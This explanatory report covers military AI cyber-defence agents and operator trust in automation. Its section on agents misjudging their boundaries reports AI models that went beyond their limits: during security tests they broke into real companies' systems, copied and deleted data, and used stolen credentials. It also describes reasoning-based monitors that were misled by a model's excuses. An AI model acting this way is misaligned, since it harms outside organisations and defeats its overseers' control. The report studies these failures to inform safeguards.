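Lawrence reports that the US Army's Project Griffin agents will start with seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. An agent with these powers could cut off an intruder or, by mistake, a healthy server within seconds, so the Army also wants ways to limit and stop it.

### How an agent works through a task

Suppose an office computer has contacted an unfamiliar server. An agent with orders to investigate and contain any intrusion would repeat four steps:

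1. It observes, by collecting the alert, the computer's recent logs and reports from other sensors.
2. It plans, by breaking the job into smaller steps and choosing the next one.
3. It uses a tool, for example to search more logs or isolate the computer.
4. It checks the result. After isolating the computer, it should confirm that the suspicious traffic has stopped and that nobody has lost a service they need.

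If a language model does the planning, it writes the next step as text, and other software turns the text into a command. That software is a good place for controls because it sits between the model and the network. Griffin's commands will go through security products such as Microsoft Defender.

This table lists several ways an operator can control an agent. In its call for proposals, the Army asks for the last three and for adjustable confidence thresholds.

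| Control | What the operator does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lists the machines and actions the agent may use | The agent can misread a limit that exists only in its instructions |
| Confidence threshold | Sets how sure the agent must be before it acts | The agent may be sure and wrong |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | It takes time, and a busy operator may approve without looking |
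| Kill switch | Stops pending actions | Finished actions stay in effect |
| Undo | Reverses a command | It can't bring back stolen data |
| Audit trail | Reviews what the agent did | It reveals mistakes only afterwards |

If an agent acts only when it is at least 90% confident, up to one action in ten can be wrong, even if its confidence estimates are accurate. An agent that took 200 actions a day could make 20 mistakes. Administrators might therefore accept a 90% threshold for a ten-minute firewall block but require a much higher one before the agent isolates a server.

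Limiting an agent's scope is the most useful control because it works before anything has gone wrong. The limit is stronger if the network enforces it. For example, an agent without an account on the payroll server can't easily damage that server, however it interprets its instructions.

### Learning to defend a simulated network

Much of the published research on defensive agents uses reinforcement learning instead of language models. These agents learn the same way as the fighter agents, except that they typically lose points when an attacker takes over a computer. They choose from a fixed list of actions, such as cleaning or restoring a computer.

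A working group of The Technical Cooperation Program, through which five English-speaking countries share defence research, runs the CAGE challenges. These are public competitions to build a defender for a simulated office network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes an entry that came second by combining several trained agents. When its developers altered the network, every version of their defender did worse. The defenders also did worse against an attacker with an unfamiliar strategy, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against, apparently because they had learned the behaviour of particular opponents.

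A simulator also determines what an agent can learn to do. In the second CAGE challenge, a defender could not patch a computer or disconnect it from the network, so an agent could not learn to isolate an infected machine, one of the first steps an analyst would consider. Canadian researchers added these actions in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) because human operators have them.

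Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which Dstl funded from 2021 to 2025, focused on responding to attacks after they are detected. Its researchers had ships and vehicles in mind, since these often carry no cyber specialist. An early simulated test compared a trained agent with a set of rules that a specialist with over ten years' experience had helped write. The agent scored higher in only about half the cases, but it adapted more easily. When the researchers added new defensive actions, it soon reached a near-perfect score, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work.

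Another British project simulated the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. Several agents shared the defence, and they could contain an infection, remove it or restore a machine. They found winning strategies over 95% of the time, even when they received only three-quarters of the alerts. A single agent rarely won. The result is promising for a ship with imperfect sensors, but the agents faced only two styles of attack and had trained against both.

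### Leaving the simulator

Emulation falls between simulation and a real network. It runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, and is slower but more realistic than simulation.

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically builds a simulator from an emulated network. Agents trained in that simulator then worked fully in the emulated network. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) describes moving attacking agents between four platforms, including emulated networks, without retraining them. The British programme tested an agent called VIRA on physical equipment. VIRA recommends or carries out simple containment steps as "first aid", so that someone without cyber training can hold off an attack until specialists take over.

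| Test | Where the agents trained | Where they had to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond CAGE*, 2022 | Simulator | Same simulator with altered networks or a new attacker | Worse in both cases |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Simulator built from an emulated network | That emulated network | Full performance |
| VIRA, by 2024 | Simulator | Test network with servers, laptops, sensors and a robot | Responses comparable to a human defender's |
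| Saika and colleagues, 2026 | One platform | Other platforms | No loss between closely matched platforms; elsewhere, wins fell from 60.5% to 45.2% |

The agents transferred well when the training network closely matched the new one. Li and colleagues ensured this by deriving the training network from the new one. An army could do the same for a network it owns, as long as it updated the simulator whenever the network changed, but a Cyber Protection Team could not easily do so for a network it has never seen.

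DARPA launched its Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE) programme to build realistic practice networks and train agents to resist advanced, persistent attackers (DARPA, 2022). *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reports that separate contractors build the simulation, the emulation and the agents. This makes it harder for developers to tailor a test to their own agent. The agents must also work in part of a real network. No result from that last step is known to be public, although one team's four-year grant, worth $6.89 million according to *DARPA CASTLE*, began in 2023.

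*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that most research with these simulators is never tested outside them, often because the simulators are too abstract. Its method trains a defending agent in simulation, then tests it on a cyber range where harmless activity continues during the attack. The harmless activity is important because an agent could defeat any intruder by disconnecting every computer, but this would also stop all work.

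### People and agents on the same side

Experiments with human participants are even rarer. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people played 40 rounds of a defence game against an AI attacker. In each round, the player chose one of six points in a network to protect while the attacker chose one to hit. The attack succeeded only if the player had left that point unprotected. Half the participants saw their results after each round. The other half also saw forecasts of how the attack might move through the network, but no recommendation about which point to protect.

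The forecasts made no reliable difference to how much data people protected. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was playing seriously, people with the forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more, which could easily be chance. If all six points were equally valuable, that would mean blocking about one extra attack in eleven. The study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so the forecasts may have helped a little.

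All the participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software and IT, but they were not trained cyber operators. They chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Aref and colleagues also ran automated defenders in the same game. These did slightly better than people in rounds 11 to 20 and slightly worse in the other three quarters of the game. People, unlike the automated defenders, tended to protect the same point again after a success, a habit an attacker might learn to exploit.

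None of these people worked in a team with an agent. Aref and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 that come closer. One paired people with agents that imitate human learning. In the other, a deceptive AI teammate lowered the team's score over successive rounds, which suggests how much harm an attacker could do by taking over a defender's agent.

Bono's email-sorting trial, described earlier, used professional analysts, but its agent couldn't change the network. No known published experiment has compared trained military operators with and without an agent that can make such changes.

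### The Army's agents

US Army Cyber Command began with GHOSTCREW, an advisory tool for red teams, which attack the Army's own systems to find weaknesses. It predicts possible routes of attack and recommends actions, but operators make the final decision, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). Roman says it lets junior operators draw on the experience of veterans. Peraton (2025), which won a contract to develop the tool further, describes software that monitors operators' activity during training and security tests. Neither the Army nor Peraton has published a comparison of red teams with and without GHOSTCREW.

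The command has since moved on to agents that do whole jobs. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, about ten people who build and train agents. DefenseScoop reports that they had agents imitating human workflows after about 45 days. By August the command had agents in red-team roles and 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents.

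Each agent has one work role, such as data engineer or network analyst, and a job qualification record like a soldier's. It trains for the role and practises on an isolated network before working on the Army's real one. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, as saying that a human watches each mission and that agents retrain after mistakes.

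A narrow role limits the damage an agent can do and lets its human supervisor know what to expect. Passing a test once is weaker evidence of skill for an agent than for a soldier, who can usually repeat the task the next day. Even the best model in the cockpit benchmark sometimes failed an emergency it had handled in another run. As with the fighter agents, correcting one fault can introduce another, so an agent should repeat its old tests after every retraining.

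Eubank says no agent has "strayed" so far. According to Ceder, he also says an agent finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The command has not disclosed what the work was or who checked it. Ceder also reports that the agent teams checked in with their human team daily. At the speed Eubank describes, each check-in would cover about three months of human work. People could review a sample of that work but could hardly approve every step, as being "in the loop" normally requires.

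Griffin is at an earlier stage. At an exercise in April 2026, the Army asked executives from 14 companies how to resist a flood of AI-driven attacks. It hoped to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The contracts came six months after the exercise. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology will share a $2.6 million pilot, which more than 100 companies had sought. The Army also wants Panoptic Junction, its monitoring tool, to start acting on the threats it finds, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

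The US Army is also planning offensive agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors about a platform named ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean deleting them or temporarily disabling them. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls this "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked computers that were not their targets. No public evidence shows that the platform exists yet.

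### Cyber Command's programme

US Cyber Command, which directs the cyber forces of all the services, had its first dedicated AI budget in fiscal 2026. That budget was $5 million, and the command has requested $138 million for 2027 and expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*.

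The 2027 money would help analysts process intelligence and speed up both malware analysis and the planning of offensive operations. It would also set up AI task forces across the command, modelled on one that its Cyber National Mission Force has had since 2024. The later fall in spending makes sense if most of the cost is in building shared systems, but agents also cost money every time they run, and that will still need funding after 2028.

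In June 2026 the commander, Gen. Joshua Rudd, told senators that many of the command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) names none of them and gives no results. An official at the command told Matishak, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing." Both may be right, because teams working separately can build useful tools. But they will also repeat each other's work, and a fault that one team finds may remain in another team's agent.

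The US military uses AI agents on its networks every day, but the public record consists almost entirely of commanders' statements. It doesn't include how many intruders the agents have caught or how many healthy machines they have disconnected.

### Depending on commercial models

The few companies that own the strongest language models can restrict who uses them to build agents. The American company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, the National Security Agency got access, but the civilian agency that protects government networks did not. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon complicated matters further.

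Cyber Command's answer is to build systems that let operators switch models. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Axios that operators should be able to use even an open-source Chinese model if they wanted one. The command can keep running a downloaded model on its own computers, so no supplier can withdraw it. But nobody at the command would know everything that went into the model's training, and a poisoned model could be hard to recognise.

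An agent that qualified with one model would also need to qualify again after switching to another. Its tools and permissions can stay the same, but the new model may plan differently, report its confidence differently and stop at different points.

Fewer models can be used for secret work because a model needs approval to run on classified networks. Anthropic was the first of the leading companies to get that approval, and OpenAI followed in 2026. Google has reportedly signed a deal as well. Cyber Command's 2027 budget request includes money for language models at several levels of classification.

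Army Cyber Command avoids the leading models, but the Army still depends on large suppliers, since one of Griffin's two contractors is Amazon's cloud business. Eubank says the command will never have enough computing power.

European forces have less choice. In July, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urged the European Union to reduce its dependence on American models. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help. This gives them some of the best tools available but also makes them more dependent on American models.

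### When agents misjudged their boundaries

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents between January and July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had made a mistake in the set-up that left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

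The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, then copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from earlier points it kept attacking.
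- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to investigate.

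In reruns with altered evidence, a clearer boundary helped some models more than others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Even these models from the same company differed, so an armed force that switches suppliers can't assume that a limit that works on one model will work on another.

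In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, which is still too often to rely on them.

Anthropic also tested its monitoring software on records of the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the network as simulated. Planted excuses caused similar errors in alert-sorting models. A monitor should therefore check an agent's actions against a list of permitted systems that the agent can't edit, whatever reasons the agent gives.

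Even with complete records, Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. An audit trail like the one the Army wants will also need a person or reliable software to review it.

Anthropic believes better isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

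A military agent that works on a live network can't be isolated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But red-team and offensive agents are told to carry out cyberattacks, and safeguards that block hacking would also block their work. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command would know in advance about the hospitals and schools in a target country. Opus 4.7's mistake suggests that an agent would need the exact addresses of those hospitals and schools, and a barrier that stops it from reaching them, because it might otherwise match a target by name.

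## When operators trust an assistant rightly and wrongly

Anyone supervising an agent like the ones that broke into real networks would have to doubt it when it misjudged its targets, and otherwise trust it enough for it to be useful. Good trust calibration therefore depends on telling right advice from wrong rather than being equally suspicious of everything.

Too little trust can also be dangerous. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air-safety investigators, describes a US Army Black Hawk that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico on a foggy night in 2015, killing seven Marines and four National Guardsmen. The crew lost their bearings shortly after take-off. They had set up the automatic hover, which might have steadied the helicopter, but engaged it far too late. ASASI treats this as a case of distrust, although the disoriented crew might instead have been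 too overloaded to engage it in time. Distrust and overload look the same from outside, which is also a problem for researchers who try to measure trust.

### How researchers measure trust

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much operators say they trust the machine | People may act differently from how they answer |
| Acceptance of advice | How often operators follow a suggestion | The rate is uninformative unless researchers know which suggestions were wrong |
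| Takeovers | When operators override the machine or switch it off | A pilot may take over out of impatience, or fail to because of other work |
| Gaze | How often operators look at what the machine is doing | Looking away can mean trust or overload |
| Checking time | How long operators spend verifying an answer | A long check can mean doubt or a confusing display |
| Body signals | Heart rate, sweating and similar signs | Stress has many causes besides distrust |

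The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared what pilots said about automation with how they used it. Seventeen Army aviators performed four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their score dropped. Each pilot completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to be 70% reliable and two with it set to 90%.

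The pilots answered six questions beforehand about their general willingness to trust automation, and twelve after each trial about the system they had just used. Those who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in this system, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Their use depended more on the task. They handed over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and communications in only 25.

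The pilots also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, which looks like poor calibration. However, the researchers made it less reliable mainly by slowing its responses and loosening its control, so pilots may not have noticed the difference in five minutes. Using it was usually sensible anyway, because scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time it was on. Seventeen pilots may also have been too few to detect a modest link between how much they said they trusted the automation and how much they used it.

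Ranes and colleagues left body signals out of their analysis of trust because they consider such signals better evidence of stress. But a presentation on dogfighting software, published by the American defence-industry association NDIA, lists heart rate and skin response as measures of trust, alongside eye tracking and takeovers. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again* describes a simulated combat mission in which four military pilots used an AI tool, and gives more weight to their behaviour than to their feelings.

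### What misplaced reliance costs

A simple model shows why how often operators accept advice is a poor guide by itself. Let *m* be the machine's accuracy and *h* the operator's accuracy when deciding alone. Let *a* be the chance that the operator follows correct advice, and *b* the chance that they follow incorrect advice. An operator who doesn't follow the advice decides alone.

When the machine is right, the team succeeds if the operator follows it, or ignores it and gets the answer anyway. When the machine is wrong, the team succeeds only if the operator ignores it and gets the answer. Team accuracy is therefore:

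*m*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)*h*

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the operator 70%, and the operator follows 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. The team is then right 90.1% of the time, barely more often than the machine alone. If the operator follows only 40% of the wrong advice, the team's accuracy rises to 92.9%.

Suspicion lowers the team's accuracy if the operator also distrusts right advice. In this example, an operator who follows just 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice reduces the team's accuracy to 83.4%, well below the machine alone. Even a fall in *a* from 95% to 85% would cancel nearly all the benefit of halving *b*, because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice.

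Bono's email-sorting trial gives a rough real-world estimate of *b*. Analysts without the agent caught 83% of the malicious emails, while those it wrongly told the emails were safe caught 54%. Solving (1 − *b*) × 0.83 = 0.54 gives a *b* of about 0.35, which in the model means that the analysts followed the wrong advice about a third of the time.

In the model, the operator is equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. That is probably optimistic, since an unusual fault or a well-hidden intruder is hard for both the operator and the machine to identify. If the operator's accuracy fell to 30% on the cases the machine gets wrong, cutting *b* from 80% to 40% would add 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.8. The model also counts all errors equally, although a missed missile matters more than an unnecessary turn.

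### Trusting software that flies the aircraft

Trust can change from minute to minute within a single flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined about 200 hours of tests that the Canadian company Ribbit carried out between 2021 and 2023. Ribbit's software could taxi, take off, cruise and land a two-seat light aircraft, with a safety pilot on board or supervising remotely. Two test pilots and three engineers later watched recordings of the flights and rated their trust from 0 to 1, as well as the trust they had needed to let the software continue. If the needed trust exceeded their actual trust, they took over.

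The crew needed much more trust on the runway and during landing than in cruise. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. The pilot became tense if the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, even when the movement was safe. In cruise, the software held course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust grew slowly.

Some takeovers had little to do with safety, so counting every takeover as a sign of distrust would have been misleading. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand out of impatience, because the software used the throttle and brakes more gently than they did. In flights that deliberately shook the aircraft to measure its stability, they also accepted more violent movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software could make finer adjustments.

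The ratings are weak evidence. The five people gave them long after the flights and based them partly on when they had taken over and how tense they appeared, so the ratings can't independently explain the takeovers. Most of the paper's authors also worked for Ribbit.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which flew an AI agent in a real fighter, tried to measure trust during flight. The University of Iowa studied whether pilots trusted the AI or took over when they should, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment from the university, which tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed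 the wider mission. The researchers tracked how often pilots switched the agent off, how often they glanced over to check it, and how hard they were working.

These measures agreed with the pilots' questionnaire answers, unlike the Army's results. But Highland and colleagues could not yet tell whether the pilots' trust was too high, too low or about right, because they would also need to know how well the agent was likely to perform at each moment.

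The NDIA presentation proposes supplying this with software that would estimate how trustworthy the agent is from its record in similar situations, then compare the estimate with the pilot's apparent trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* reports that the company SoarTech tested a display of the AI's trustworthiness for DARPA's programme, but gives no results. An estimate based on past performance would be least dependable against an enemy who does something new.

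A later study partly funded by the programme, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agents' control of them was simulated. With the system, pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. These results are promising, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. A pilot who watches the agent less will have more time for other work even if the agent is about to make a mistake.

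Pilots who direct several drones must also decide whether one drone's error is a reason to distrust the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which 13 current and retired fighter pilots monitored groups of four drones. One unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust. This is sensible if the fault is a broken sensor in one aircraft, but if all four run the same software, the others may make the same mistake in the same situation.

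### A system that takes the controls from F-16 pilots

The best field evidence on military pilots' trust concerns older automation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. If a jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are unconscious or too disoriented to respond to a warning.

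Pilots can switch the ground-collision avoidance system off, so its designers needed pilots to accept it. The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the collision. To find out when an automatic pull-up would feel too early, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. If pilots would normally pull up two seconds before the last instant at which the jet could still clear the ground, the system has those two seconds in which to act without annoying them. The designers called this window the "nuisance budget".

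Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. Avoiding false alarms did most to earn the pilots' trust in the system. They also valued its reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the display in front of the pilot move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, and the pilots said these helped them anticipate it. In contrast, the crews who tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tolerated some false triggers, but those only rearranged a display.

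Test pilots had seen Auto-GCAS work many times, unlike most squadron pilots. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported on first-year interviews with F-16 pilots and judged that the pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware, and gained trust when they heard that the system had saved lives.

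This success also created a new risk. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, and Ho and colleagues found that the display could change how pilots fly. Pilots who count on the system to rescue them lose some of the safety it was supposed to add.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is older. No other system in this reference can match that record of lives saved in service. But Auto GCAS does only one thing, rarely acts, and leaves no doubt afterwards about whether it worked. Users of an assistant that answers questions or closes alerts rely on it for many tasks and often can't tell whether it was right. Designers of such assistants can pay the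 same attention to false alarms, but they can't expect users to learn as easily how far to trust them.

### Following advice against one's own judgement

People can also rely on a machine they distrust. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to secure a work laptop with a chatbot's help. For the first three of five tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or switching off the automatic screen lock.

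Participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks with bad advice by following it. Some of them had doubts. One asked repeatedly for a reason to trust the password advice and never got a good one, but still combined the name of a person with the name of a pet. Another had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions and followed them for lack of any experience with firewalls. (The paper also reports that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some. This would make at least 20 tasks, so one of the counts must be wrong or use a different definition.)

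When the chatbot correctly explained where to find a setting, people tended to trust its advice about the setting too, even if that advice was bad. They lost trust in the chatbot when they couldn't find a button, even if its advice was good.

The experiment probably overstates how often people would give in, because participants had no internet access and their written instructions were to act on the chatbot's advice. An analyst with colleagues and other tools has more ways to resist. But a new soldier who has been told to use an approved assistant may feel similar pressure, and the study shows that someone with a low trust score could still follow bad advice.

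### Automation bias, experience and time pressure

Published experiments provide little evidence on automation bias in military staff, so the evidence comes mostly from related questions. In the Army's four-task experiment, pilots were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when they reported a higher workload (an average rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not). This suggests that busy operators accept suggestions more readily, including bad ones if the machine makes any. It does not prove bias, since handing over a task when overloaded is often the right decision.

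Pearson (2016) reports an apparently opposite result. In the experiment, 126 people had to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. People trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and they trusted the human more when the route seemed riskier. The results may be compatible, because a busy person can trust a machine less and still use it more. The convoy task also provided a human adviser, which a pilot alone in a cockpit does not have.

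Workload is only a rough measure of time pressure. A pilot with one decision and five seconds may have a different problem from a pilot with four tasks and five minutes. To separate the effects of time pressure and workload, researchers would have to give operators the same wrong advice with different deadlines and count how often they followed it.

Experience with the subject itself seems to help people spot bad advice. Most participants in the chatbot study rejected the advice to disable the screen lock because they understood the danger of leaving a screen open. More of them accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, since extra protection sounds sensible. Most of those who rejected it knew that such programs conflict with each other.

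General suspicion of AI was less useful. One participant who said "I dislike AI" still opened the firewall ports that the chatbot recommended. The Army pilots' past use of automation also did not predict how much they relied on it. Expertise can even mislead. It may have done so in the simulated take-offs at Telluride, where the assistant's wrong advice about flaps matched what most pilots had learned on other aircraft.

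### Introducing crews to an AI teammate

If knowing the subject protects people, knowing the machine might too. A model card is a short document that describes how an AI model works, what it does well and where it fails. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a model card with practising. The researchers divided 60 university students and staff, nearly all of whom played video games, into three groups of 20.

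Each person flew one aircraft in a simple computer game and gave orders to an AI agent that flew another. They had to identify targets on a map, then fly closer to identify the targets' weapons, which could damage their aircraft. The agent's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. One group read a six-page card beforehand, another played a practice round with the agent, and the third had only basic instructions. All three groups then played four rounds of four minutes each.

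| | Model card | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Questions about the agent answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Typical approach | Gave the agent the dangerous work; used its automatic mode least | Experimented with the automatic mode early on | Found the same strategy more slowly |

The differences in score and understanding were small enough to be chance, but the groups behaved differently. People who had read the card were quick to send the agent towards the weapons, but many then avoided all risk to their own aircraft, even though the highest scores required some. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were bolder, but reported more effort and frustration. Most participants found the agent's decision formulas too complicated to use during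 the game.

Seven people sent the agent so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft, and some lost the round. A fighter pilot who doesn't trust a drone could be distracted in the same way, with worse consequences.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a card with structured practice and free experimentation. Their agent followed fixed rules, so a six-page card could describe it accurately. A card for a language model could list its known weaknesses, but readers could not use the card to predict the model's next answer, so practice matters more. Among people who had read the card or practised, those who already knew about AI answered fewer questions about this agent correctly than those who did not, perhaps because they expected it to work like others they had seen.

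### Do the usual remedies work?

Designers often try to prevent misplaced trust by having the machine explain its actions. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 Army aviators on a version of the same four-task exercise. The software estimated each pilot's workload to decide when automation should help. In some sessions but not others, it displayed what the automation was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether pilots chose to hand over a task or the software took it from them.

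The explanatory display increased pilots' workload and did not reliably increase their trust. Pilots understood and predicted the situation better without it. Letting them choose when to hand over a task helped more. They kept a better grasp of events and spent less time needlessly watching tasks the automation was handling. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanation by default and letting pilots call it up.

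That result applies to a permanent panel on a busy screen. Analysts usually have more time to read an explanation, but it may not improve their decisions. An explanation helps only if the operator can check it against a source other than the assistant. In the chatbot study, the explanations were part of the deception. The bad chatbot's stated reason for short passwords was that long ones were outdated, and its reason for extra antivirus software was that one program might catch what another missed.

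Confidence scores are quicker to read. The NDIA presentation cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which confidence information that changed with the situation improved trust calibration more than a single figure for overall reliability. For example, suppose the machine is 98% accurate in four-fifths of cases and 58% accurate in the rest, which averages 90%. An operator who is right 70% of the time should follow it in the first group and decide alone in the second, which would bring team accuracy to 92.4%. An operator who knew only the 90% average would have no reason to treat any case differently.

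This gain disappears if the machine gives high confidence scores to wrong answers. If an attacker planted a plausible excuse, as in Canale's tests, a high confidence score could draw the analyst's attention away from the alert. Units would need to check the scores against real outcomes.

Training with deliberate failures aims to lower *b* by showing operators what wrong advice looks like. Using an unreliable machine may not be enough by itself, since the Army pilots used the 70% and 90% versions equally. Trainers would probably have to point out each failure afterwards and include subtle ones, or trainees would learn to catch only the obvious ones. They also need to keep the failure rate realistic. If a machine fails in half the drills but in a tenth of real cases, trainees may learn to reject good advice, which substantially worsens results in the model.

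Another remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents the advice from shaping their first look at the evidence, but it leaves them with the question of what to do when they disagree. Suppose a decision has two options, such as closing or escalating an alert, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. With accuracies of 70% and 90%, they will disagree in 34% of cases:

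- Machine right, operator wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%
- Operator right, machine wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%

The machine is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%, so an operator who always sticks to the first answer would lose the machine's advantage. Disagreement is useful mainly as a signal to look again or ask a colleague. An analyst could take the time to do this for a sample of alerts, or before isolating an important server, but a pilot with 15 seconds to avoid a missile could not. The pilot studies described here did not test this method.

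### Loss of skill

All these remedies work only if the operator can still do the job. Skills fade without practice, and operators get little practice when an assistant does most of the work. Vogl and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Kayes and Yoon that links aviation accidents to pilots who left too much of the thinking to automation. The experiment by Vogl and colleagues did not measure loss of skill, and could hardly have done so in a few sessions.

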